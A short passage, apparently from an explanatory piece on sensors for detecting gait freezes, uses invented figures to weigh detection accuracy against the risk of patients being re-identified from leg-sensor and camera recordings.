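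Measuring both accuracy and the risk of identification could change a clinic's choice. In the earlier invented example, the leg sensor alone caught 86 of 100 freezes and the camera alone caught 84. Suppose an attacker could identify 95 of 100 patients from both recordings together, 60 from the leg sensor alone and 94 from the camera alone. Dropping the camera would then protect 35 of the 100 patients from being identified, while dropping the leg sensor would protect only one. An experiment would need many more patients than the 35 in the São Paulo data, because in a group that small a difference of two freezes in 100 could easily be chance.
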